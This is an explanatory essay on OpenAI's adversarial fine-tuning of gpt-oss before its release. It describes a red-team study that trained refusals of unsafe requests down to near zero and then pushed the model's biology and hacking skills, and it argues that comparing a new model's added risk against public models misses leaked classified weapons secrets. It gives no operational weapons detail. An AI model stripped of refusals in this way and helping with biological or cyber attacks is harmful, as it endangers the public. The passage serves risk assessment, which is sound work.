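Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it attacked the model much harder than most academic groups can. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They further trained the larger version of gpt-oss (about 120 billion weights) with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for successful answers.

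The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including the WMDP biology and chemistry questions and laboratory protocols to which another model had added errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

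The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing. Training on hacking challenges barely helped, and no version of the model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and this contributed to the decision to publish.

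Their comparison can be written as a difference:

$$\text{added risk} = R(\text{new model}) - R(\text{best public model})$$

The risk a new model adds depends on how much more it can do than public models. Where public models already do well, that difference can be small even if the new model is quite dangerous. This is a reasonable way to think about general skill in biology, because withholding one model achieves little if people can download an equally good one. For a classified fact, however, public models should do no better than informed guessing, since none has learned it from the secret documents. Any such fact the new model reveals is therefore added risk. Comparing its test scores with other models' would miss this risk completely, because a model can be mediocre at nuclear engineering and still contain one correct secret figure.

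The two cases also call for different attacks. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable the model could become, so it made sense to teach the model whatever they could. Someone looking for leaked secrets has to keep the secrets out of the training text. The users of concern also differ. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, whereas design secrets may be most useful to experts who already have a weapons program.

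A weapons laboratory could still make an effort on the same scale, using its best training methods and a large budget to try to recover the secrets from its own model before release. Because it knows the secrets, it would recognize even a partial recovery without having to compare the model with other public models.

Wallace and colleagues caution against relying only on added risk, because a series of releases could each appear to add little risk but together reach a dangerous level. With secrets, the measure would fail after a single mistake, because once one released model had leaked a design figure, every later model containing that figure would appear to add no risk.
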